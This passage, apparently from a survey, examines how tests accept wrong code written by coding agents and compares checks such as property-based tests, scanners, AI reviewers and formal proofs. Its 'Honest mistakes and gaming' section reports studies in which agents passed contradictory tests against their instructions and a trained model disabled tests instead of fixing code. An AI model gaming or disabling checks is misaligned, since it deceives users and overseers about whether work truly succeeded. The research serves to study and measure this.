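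The argument goes back to research on older repair tools. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied SPR and Prophet, two successors to GenProg, on 69 real defects. For most of the programs, the tools typically tried hundreds of times more wrong patches that passed the tests than correct patches. The ratio was only in the tens for PHP, which had by far the largest test suite. Letting the tools try more kinds of patch made correct patches available for more defects, but the tools often found fewer correct patches. Testing the extra candidates took time, and a wrong patch that passed could end the search before the tool reached a correct one.

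SPR and Prophet still did much better than GenProg because they didn't rely on tests alone. Prophet, for instance, had learned from successful human patches which changes to try first. Its standard search could produce a correct patch for 19 defects, and for 15 of them the first patch to pass the tests was correct.

#### Later passes are less reliable

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) applied the argument to language models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems. They accepted solutions that passed each benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to judge whether those solutions were correct.

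They found that later passes were more often wrong. This is because a model solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts, so most later attempts are at hard tasks, where *c* is small compared with *w*.

Their model of this process uses values based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept a quarter of wrong attempts. These values give the following results for 1,000 tasks:

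| Attempt that first passes | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 559 | 110 | 84% |
| Second | 85 | 61 | 58% |
| Third | 28 | 39 | 42% |
| Any later attempt | 44 | 73 | 38% |

The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong solution does. If it does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts, because the third adds more wrong solutions than correct ones. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed ten times as much harm, the best choice for almost all of their models was not to attempt the tasks. These results ignore the cost of computing, so cheaper computing wouldn't change them.

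Retrying also can't make a weak model match a strong one, however many attempts it gets, if the strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's *passing* attempts. This was true of several models in the study when compared with GPT-4o. The study used old models and short problems, so its optimal numbers of attempts don't carry over to current agents, but the argument applies wherever tests accept some wrong code.

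Agents working on a new issue usually have no tests for it, so some write their own to choose between patches. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with such tests on the benchmark SWT-Bench. 47.8% of the selected patches passed the benchmark's hidden tests, but the selection rejected four fifths of the patches that would have passed.

### Revising code to satisfy a test

Agents can also use a failed test to improve their code. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works on TDD-Bench Verified, a set of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one tool wrote a patch and another used the issue to write a test. If the patch failed the test, a language model could revise either of them, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then ran the benchmark's hidden tests.

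| Model and stage | Passed the generated test | Of these, failed hidden tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before revision | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, before revision | 176 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 | 35.9% |

The shares rise only slightly because most of the patches are the same before and after revision. Revising produced 22 new passes for each model, and 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. About 60% of the passes gained through revision were therefore wrong.

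In one task, Django's admin pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. The generated test checked one simple value. The revised patch displayed that value correctly but showed an empty placeholder for values that couldn't be converted to JSON. It failed a hidden test that requires Django to show such values in their original form.

The 60% doesn't show that revision made the code worse. Only patches that had failed the generated test were revised, so their tasks were probably harder, and some hidden tests reject correct code. Eight of Claude's 22 new passes were correct, though one of these had passed the hidden tests before revision. Two other patches stopped passing the hidden tests, so the number of patches passing them rose by five overall.

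Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the generated test and telling the model only whether its patch had passed. This produced 18 new passes for Claude, 13 of which failed the hidden tests. When they also withheld other debugging information, there were 14 new passes, 8 of which failed. With such small numbers, it's unclear whether hiding the test reduced overfitting, but some overfitting remained.

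Better tests helped more, but even when the models could see the benchmark's own tests for the issue, 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke other behavior that the project's tests cover. So other tests are still needed to catch damage elsewhere. Wu and colleagues point out that a test used to guide a revision is still worth keeping but is no longer an independent check.

### What a reward for passing teaches

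In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely in future. For code, the reward is often 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average across those attempts.

Suppose a model writes eight versions of `last_lines`, and each earns a reward of 1 if it passes the three functional tests from the first section and 0 if it doesn't. Four versions fail. Of the four that pass, one checks file names and three don't. The average reward is 0.5, so each passing version scores 0.5 above average, and training reinforces all four equally, with or without the check. Training would also reinforce a version that passes by some shortcut, without doing the job in general, as much as a real solution.

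A property that doesn't affect the reward gets no direct training signal. Security could still improve or worsen indirectly, depending on whether secure programs pass the functional tests more or less often than insecure ones.

If all eight attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task. Tests that reject every reasonable solution therefore mostly waste computing time. Tests that accept some wrong solutions, or reject some correct ones, can train the model to write worse code.

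### How much do wrong rewards matter?

Random errors in test results seem to do little harm to training at moderate rates. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP and deliberately reversed some test results. In the main experiment, they reversed the results for a whole group of attempts at once. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the score with accurate results, although a loss of up to 2.9 points is within the uncertainty at 20%. Performance dropped substantially at 40% and above.

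Random errors largely cancel out. If one group in five is reversed, four updates push the model the right way for every one that pushes it the wrong way, so on average it still learns in the right direction, at 60% of the usual strength. But a gap in a test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so those errors don't cancel out. Plesner and colleagues say their experiments don't cover such errors.

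Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this kind of error directly, with a plan registered in advance. Zhang compared two rewards for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks. One used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred different generated tests per task. On new tasks, judged by the larger kind of test suite, the model trained with more tests scored only 0.2 points higher. The data make a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely.

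The original tests rewarded wrong code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and confirmed that about 48% had real bugs. But such programs were as common in the first steps of training as later, and the model had made the same mistakes before training began. This suggests that training preserved existing errors rather than teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests. Two other small models gave similar results. All three were tiny by current standards and trained for only 400 steps, so a more capable model might still learn to exploit such gaps.

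Systematic errors can do more damage in other settings. Zhang describes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which learning stalled or collapsed when certain wrong answers were consistently rewarded. The outcome depended on which wrong answers were rewarded, as well as how many. The researchers introduced these errors deliberately, unlike the gaps in MBPP, which were already there.

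#### Training on real repositories

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the training of real coding agents. The researchers audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built the same way as SWE-bench, and used it to train a 9-billion-parameter model.

Before training, the model produced 1,854 different passing patches on a set of audited tasks, and the researchers counted 26.1% of them as wrong. For comparison, the stronger tests written by Yu and colleagues rejected about a fifth of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers counted a patch as wrong only if two language models agreed that it was and a small program demonstrated the damage. This rule misses incomplete fixes, so the true rate could be higher. But when two of the researchers checked 15 of these patches by hand, one agreed that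 10 were wrong and the other agreed on 12.

The researchers then turned the demonstrations into 493 extra tests and trained the model with and without them. The extra tests made no detectable difference to scores on new tasks. They also had little effect on the errors they targeted. Training with the extra tests raised the model's pass rate on them by only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points in the two runs compared. When the model trained without them, the share of its passing patches that they would have rejected stayed at about 19% on the affected tasks throughout training.

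This is weak evidence that false acceptance is harmless. The extra tests covered only 143 of the 512 training tasks and caught only a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample. The final scores also came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, whose own tests accept wrong patches, so a model that had become more careful might not have scored higher. Zhang and colleagues mention another study, Arctic-SWE, that reported a gain from stronger tests on a much larger set of tasks, though it ran each experiment only once.

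Tests that reject correct code had a clearer effect. When the researchers repaired or replaced the tasks that had such tests, scores rose by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three runs. In one of the faulty tasks, the model had to make pandas, a data-analysis library, warn users about an outdated feature. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the hidden test required the developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence earned a reward. Four of the others failed only because their wording differed. The training therefore rewarded the model for guessing or remembering the text.

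Adding tests can cause more correct code to be rejected. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a training problem where generated tests cut the false-positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also reduced the share of correct solutions accepted from 100% to 80.52%.

### Including security in the reward

Rewarding security is an obvious way to train for it, but the reward must give different scores to secure and insecure code. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) proposes a reward that is 60% functional and 40% security, with the security part based on warnings from the scanner Bandit. In its pilot evaluation, Bandit gave no warnings for any of the programs, so they all got the full security score. If that happened during training, the security part would add 0.4 to every reward and would not change how attempts compare with each other.

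Adding the two scores together also means that a program that does nothing could earn 0.4, because the scanner has nothing to flag. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) tries to prevent this. It uses a second language model to look for vulnerabilities, and gives a high security reward only if the new code also keeps the structure of the model's original answer. It penalizes code that is secure but unusable.

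But similarity to an earlier answer is a rough substitute for testing whether the code works. The researchers used it because writing good tests for so many different requests would take a lot of work. Relying on similarity could discourage a fix that needs a different design, and if the original answer was wrong, staying close to it preserves the mistake.

Rewarding secure code during training can probably work, since *SecureVibe* reported better results on two security benchmarks after such training. But as with SecureForge's prompts, a model trained against a scanner or another language model might learn to avoid only the flaws that the scanner or other model can detect.

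### Honest mistakes and gaming

Most of the wrong code described so far looks like honest error, a real attempt at the task with a fault that the tests happen to miss. In gaming, the agent passes the tests in a way it has good reason to know the user doesn't want. The code passes in both cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. They told agents to follow the description if the two disagreed, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions. One version changes a single expected answer. The other keeps the correct answer and adds a test that requires a different one, so no consistent program can pass both tests.

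On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the first version and 54% of the second. The 54% is better evidence of gaming because the first version changes only one answer. SWE-bench issues are often vague, so an agent might in good faith take that changed test as a guide to what the user wants. On short, clearly described puzzles from LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the first version.

Instructions made a large difference on the contradictory puzzles. GPT-5 passed 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. OpenAI's o3 still passed 33% of the time with the strict prompt. Letting agents stop and ask for human help also reduced GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

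Hiding the tests reduced gaming almost to zero but also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance and prevented some of the gaming. Averaged over all the models, repeated attempts with feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the gaming rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

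These rates don't measure how often agents game tests in normal work, where most tests match the request. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

#### Is training the cause?

Reinforcement learning plausibly causes models to game tests, because a shortcut that passes earns the same reward as a real solution. Ahmed and colleagues cite some direct evidence from Baker and colleagues, who found that training a frontier model on repository tasks led it to disable tests instead of improving the code.

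*ImpossibleBench* can't show whether training caused the behaviour it measured, because it compares finished models that differ in size, data and many other respects. It includes no version of GPT-5 trained without test rewards, for example. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally gamed the tests more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so less than the older, less capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the study can't explain why.

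By contrast, Zhang found no sign of deliberate exploitation in the largest group of errors from the small models trained on MBPP, even though gaps in their tests rewarded wrong code for hundreds of steps. A gap in the tests is therefore not enough to make every model game them. The model must also find the shortcut during training, and a stronger model with access to the test files has more opportunity to do so.

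## Which other checks catch what tests miss?

Property-based tests, security scanners, AI reviewers and formal proofs all find faults that ordinary tests miss, but each has gaps or raises false alarms. Proofs cover the most because they apply to every permitted input. They have recently become easy to produce for small programs, and the harder part is now stating correctly what the program should do.

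PatchDiff and SWE-ABS found wrong patches using the reference patch. A new issue has no reference patch, so a developer needs another way to decide what counts as correct. The table shows what each check uses instead and whether it would catch the two faults in `last_lines`, the function from the first section.

| Check | Source of the right answer | Returns the whole file when n is 0 | Opens a file outside the logs folder |
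|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by the agent | The agent's reading of the request | Only if the agent thinks of zero | Only if it thinks of the attack |
| Property-based test | A rule for all permitted inputs | Very likely caught | Only with a rule about folders |
| Fuzzing for crashes | None, except that the program shouldn't crash | Missed | Missed |
| Security scanner | A list of risky patterns | Missed | Probably caught |
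| Review by another model | The reviewer's reading of the request | Possibly caught | Possibly caught |
| Formal proof | A formal specification | Caught if the specification covers zero | Only if the specification restricts file names |

### Tests that agents write

An agent can write tests from the text of an issue and use them to screen its own patches. In the *SWT-Bench* (2024) experiment from the previous section, 47.8% of the patches that remained after screening passed the hidden tests, more than double the share without screening. But screening also removed four fifths of the patches that would have passed.

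Suppose 20 out of 100 patches are correct, which was roughly the success rate of the best agents at the time. At those rates, screening would keep about four correct patches and four wrong ones. It would remove the other 76 wrong patches, but also 16 correct ones. That could suit a team that has to read every patch, but not one that wants to fix as many issues as possible.

Newer models write much better tests. *SWEPatchTest* used 12 combinations of model and harness to write tests for 619 tasks, then ran the tests on an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task. The table shows three of the strongest combinations.

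| Model | Reproduced the issue | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No mistakes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

Tests reproduce an issue if they fail on the faulty program and pass with the reference patch. The last column gives the share of tasks where the tests did this, accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one. This measure is very strict because one misjudged patch out of more than a hundred is enough to fail. The two columns before it better indicate how the tests would treat a typical patch. They show that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected about half of the correct patches. The tasks were also harder than average, because the researchers had removed issues that their trial agents could consistently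 reproduce.

The labels "correct" and "incorrect" come from the benchmarks' own tests, so when those tests miss a wrong patch, an agent's test that catches it can be counted as mistaken. The researchers left out tasks whose official tests looked weak or too specific, which should reduce this problem but can't remove it.

The labels can be hard to interpret, as one task shows. Caddy, a web server, failed to start if its `default_bind` setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test reproduced the failure but ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, and rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The issue doesn't mention the order or the empty setting.

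### Property-based testing and fuzzing

An ordinary test compares the result for one input with one expected answer. A property-based test checks a rule, such as "the output is in order", on many generated inputs. If an input breaks the rule, the testing library looks for a smaller input that also breaks it, which makes the fault easier to understand.

A rule for `last_lines` could be that the result has n lines, or as many as the file has if that is fewer. If the generator draws n from zero upwards, the test will soon try zero and expose the fault, even if the programmer never thought of that case. The same test would miss the path traversal, because it uses ordinary log files and checks only the number of lines. To catch that, somebody would have to add a rule that the function never opens a file outside the logs folder, and a generator that produces names containing `../`.

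A rule can also be too weak. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sorting function can lose some of the numbers it receives and still return the rest in order. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that drops repeated numbers. A second rule that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, catches this.

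To measure how well agents write property-based tests, Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing only bugs that the libraries' existing tests missed. Agents had to work out the rules from the documentation. When told to use property-based testing, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. When asked more generally to write a failing test, Opus 4.8 stopped after exposing one bug in a library. Agents would probably find a smaller share of the bugs in ordinary software, because the researchers chose bugs that a property-based test can catch. However, the researchers also dropped problems that two models solved completely, which lowered the rates.

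Naziri and colleagues tried the method on real software, including the database PostgreSQL and the compilers GCC and Clang. They used Agentic-PBT, a set of instructions that directs a coding agent to find rules, test them and report failures. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which described bugs that others had reported independently. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65, rejected 3 and not yet ruled on the other 68. False alarms were more common in an earlier study, in which Agentic-PBT's developers tested Python packages and judged that only 28 of 50 sampled reports described real bugs.

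Fuzzing also runs a program on many generated inputs, often made by randomly changing valid ones, but usually detects only crashes. It therefore needs no rule about correct output and can run unattended for days. In 12-hour runs on the compilers and PostgreSQL, specialised fuzzers executed more of the code than Agentic-PBT. On the compilers, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes, the fuzzer GrayC found 4 and Agentic-PBT found 4, with no crash in common. But most of the bugs Agentic-PBT found were wrong results, which a search for crashes would miss.

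Watching for crashes can still expose bad patches. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, a tool that checks for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches from older repair systems, but it also rejected a valid patch because of an unrelated bug already in the program. Fuzzing can also catch excessive time and memory use if the tool monitors for it. *SAFuzz* (2026) reports that unit tests written by language models missed such faults, and that about 21% of the tests were invalid.

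Setting up these methods often takes more effort than running them. Someone has to write the code that starts the program and feeds it inputs, though Naziri and colleagues needed only about 30 minutes for each type of software, with a model's help. Inputs with a strict format are harder to generate. According to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), ordinary random changes to inputs are largely ineffective for network protocols and specialised file formats, probably because the program rejects most of the changed inputs before they reach the code of interest.

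### Security scanners

A static scanner can examine code that the tests never run, and it takes almost no effort to use, but somebody has to deal with its warnings. Chen and colleagues checked Semgrep's warnings by hand. At the rates they found, a developer would read about nine warnings for each definite vulnerability, or two for each piece of code with at least a possible vulnerability.

A scanner is more useful for checking new code if it reports only the warnings that a patch introduces. The developer then doesn't have to read hundreds of old warnings, but the new ones are no more accurate. A clean result also doesn't show that the code is safe. For example, a scanner that looks for path traversal would miss the flaw in Django's password check that leaked usernames through its timing.

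### Review by another model

A second model can read a patch and comment on it as a human reviewer would. It can detect a misunderstood request or a missing security check without a specification and without running the code. However, it may misinterpret the request in the same way as the model that wrote the patch.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 584 pull requests, each of which had introduced a known defect into an open-source project. The best systems found about a third of the defects, and the commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. Human review had let all of these defects through, so an AI reviewer that finds a third of them is useful as an extra check. But these are old public projects, so some models may have seen the fixes in training.

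*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) measured how many of the problems raised by human reviewers a model also finds. Across 350 pull requests, eight models found 15% to 31% of these problems when they saw only the changed lines. All eight did worse when they also received the surrounding files and other context. Human comments aren't a perfect standard, since reviewers disagree and some comments are about taste. Even so, the result suggests that AI review is a poor replacement for human review. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review declined while AI reviewers came to cover most pull requests.

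Both rates measure missed problems but not false alarms. A reviewer could find every defect by objecting to every line. The first *CR-Bench* (2026) paper describes a trade-off in practice between cautious reviewers, which miss serious defects, and thorough ones, which overwhelm developers with comments of little use.

### Formal verification

Formal verification relies on a proof instead of test examples. Someone first writes a specification in a precise language, with preconditions that define which inputs are allowed and postconditions that define what must be true of the result. A program called a verifier then checks a proof that the code meets the postconditions for every allowed input. Dafny and Lean are languages with such a checker, and Verus is a verifier for the programming language Rust.

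The table shows three possible postconditions for a function that should return the largest number in a non-empty list. It also shows whether each one would allow the results 7, 8 and 0 for the list [5, 3, 7].

| Postcondition | 7 | 8 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is not negative | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| No number in the list is greater than the result | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
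| No number in the list is greater than the result, and the result is in the list | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A proof of the third postcondition guarantees the right answer for every list, including lists that no test covers. The second postcondition can also be proved for a function that returns the largest number plus one. The first, an example from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), accepts a function that always returns 0 and rejects the right answer for a list of negative numbers. A specification, like a test, can therefore accept wrong code or reject correct code.

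A proof also covers only the properties in its specification. Someone could fix `last_lines` for n = 0 and prove that it always returns the last n lines of the named file, but that proof would still hold if the named file were `../settings/passwords.txt`, which the function should not expose.

#### Proofs have become cheap

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether models could produce verified programs, and their success rate was 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. By then, the best score on the narrower task of filling in missing proof steps in Dafny programs had already risen from about 68% to about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

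*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested writing code, specifications and proofs separately, using 1,006 programming-competition problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of them but a correct specification for only 57.16%. Given the specification and the code, it produced a valid proof for 13.82%. When it had to produce all three from the problem description, it succeeded on 6.76%.

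Five months later, Claude Opus 5.5 could write the proofs that had been the obstacle. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the problems into Lean, which gave 1,325 statements to prove. Opus 5.5 proved all of them, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. This isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's result, because Opus 5.5 worked in another language and could submit up to 40 versions of each proof instead of one. But 71% of the proofs passed at the first submission. Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when it used Verus.

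Serbanuta and colleagues were testing their own verifier, but Lean checks each proof mechanically, so a false proof is unlikely. An error in the translation is more plausible. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications. The researchers checked 211 of the other 349, mostly with an AI agent, and found no mistakes. The remaining 138 are unchecked. The problems are short and precisely worded, so these costs don't carry over to a large repository with a vague issue.

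#### The specification can be wrong

Even experts write incomplete specifications. Xie and colleagues tested their own by running the postconditions on deliberately wrong outputs, and found that 60 accepted some of them. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list. The draft specification accepted -9 and -8, which are not valid positions in any list.

A high verification rate can also be weak evidence that programs are correct. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system that writes Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those, Dafny checked properties such as whether the program always finishes, but didn't prove that the result was right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification, but that figure is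 a poor measure of quality because a postcondition written directly into the program can be just as good.

Vempaty and colleagues require such a link in their own system, yet 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks and 14.8% on another. If the tests and tools are sound, the specifications for those programs didn't fully express the task.

Code can also mislead the models that are supposed to check it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that models wrote after seeing both a description and a faulty program. In most cases the verifier did not accept the faulty program. When it did, the specification more often matched the fault than was simply too weak to catch it. For GPT-5.4 mini, the specification matched the fault in 17 cases and was too weak in 12 in one setting, and the counts were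 21 and 13 in another. It is therefore safer to write the specification from the request before the model sees any code.

### Stricter checks also reject good code

When the set of patches is fixed, requiring every patch to pass more tests can only reduce the number accepted. Wu and colleagues note that this doesn't show whether the rejected patches were wrong. The same is true of any other check that can reject a patch.

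The trade-off depends on how well the new check separates correct patches from wrong ones. The leading agent on SWE-bench Verified had 394 passing patches, of which 311 were correct and 83 wrong by the standard of SWE-ABS. If a developer screened them with tests like GPT-5.6 Sol's, which accepted 50.2% of correct patches and at most 11.4% of wrong ones, about 156 correct patches and 9 wrong ones would remain. The share that is correct would rise from 79% to 94%, but the tests would also reject 155 correct patches.

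That is optimistic, because the incorrect patches in *SWEPatchTest* had failed the official tests, while these 83 had passed them and are probably harder to catch. If the new tests accepted half of the wrong patches and half of the correct ones, the share would stay at 79% and the developer would have discarded half of the correct patches without any benefit.

Some filters do better than others. Wu and colleagues describe a comparison across ten older repair tools that counted how often a tool's top-ranked patch was correct. PATCH-SIM lowered the count from 176 to 127, while PRISM raised it to 185. A filter can raise the count by removing a wrong top-ranked patch so that a correct one takes its place.

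The rule about shrinking applies only if the patches stay the same. An agent that sees the extra tests and tries again may repair a patch that would otherwise have failed. It may also run out of time, or fit its code to a mistaken test. When a check often raises false alarms, as scanners do, having someone review a flagged patch can be better than rejecting it automatically.

### What an evaluation should report

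A single score hides most of these differences. Wu and colleagues propose describing the evidence behind each verdict in five parts. The examples in the last column come from studies in this and earlier sections.

| Part | What to report | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and exposure of the tests | Who wrote the tests, and what the agent saw of them or their results | About 60% of the passes that agents gained by revising code to fit a visible test were wrong |
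| Behaviour covered | Which features, inputs and attacks the checks include | In SusVibes, code with a known vulnerability passes every functional test |
| Source of the right answers | Where expected results come from, and whether one model wrote both the code and the check | A model that sees faulty code may write a specification to match |
| Reliability of the run | Software versions, which tests ran, and how errors and timeouts counted | A fault in SWE-bench's parser hid 79 wrong patches in the Verified subset |
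| Final judgement | Who settled doubtful cases, by what rule, and how many remain open | The treatment of undecided patches moves the PatchDiff estimate from 11% to 31% |

Strong evidence in one part of the profile doesn't make up for weak evidence in another. A proof, for example, has excellent coverage of inputs but is little help if its specification came from the faulty code.

Wu and colleagues also ask for the number of patches the agent tried, its rule for stopping, and the number of patches left after each check. For each added check, an evaluation should report the wrong patches it caught, the correct ones it rejected, the cases it left undecided, and the time and money it took. Checks that rely on the reference patch need a separate result, because nobody has that patch while the issue is still open. Wu and colleagues haven't measured whether different people would fill in the profile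 the same way, or whether it would help maintainers make better decisions.
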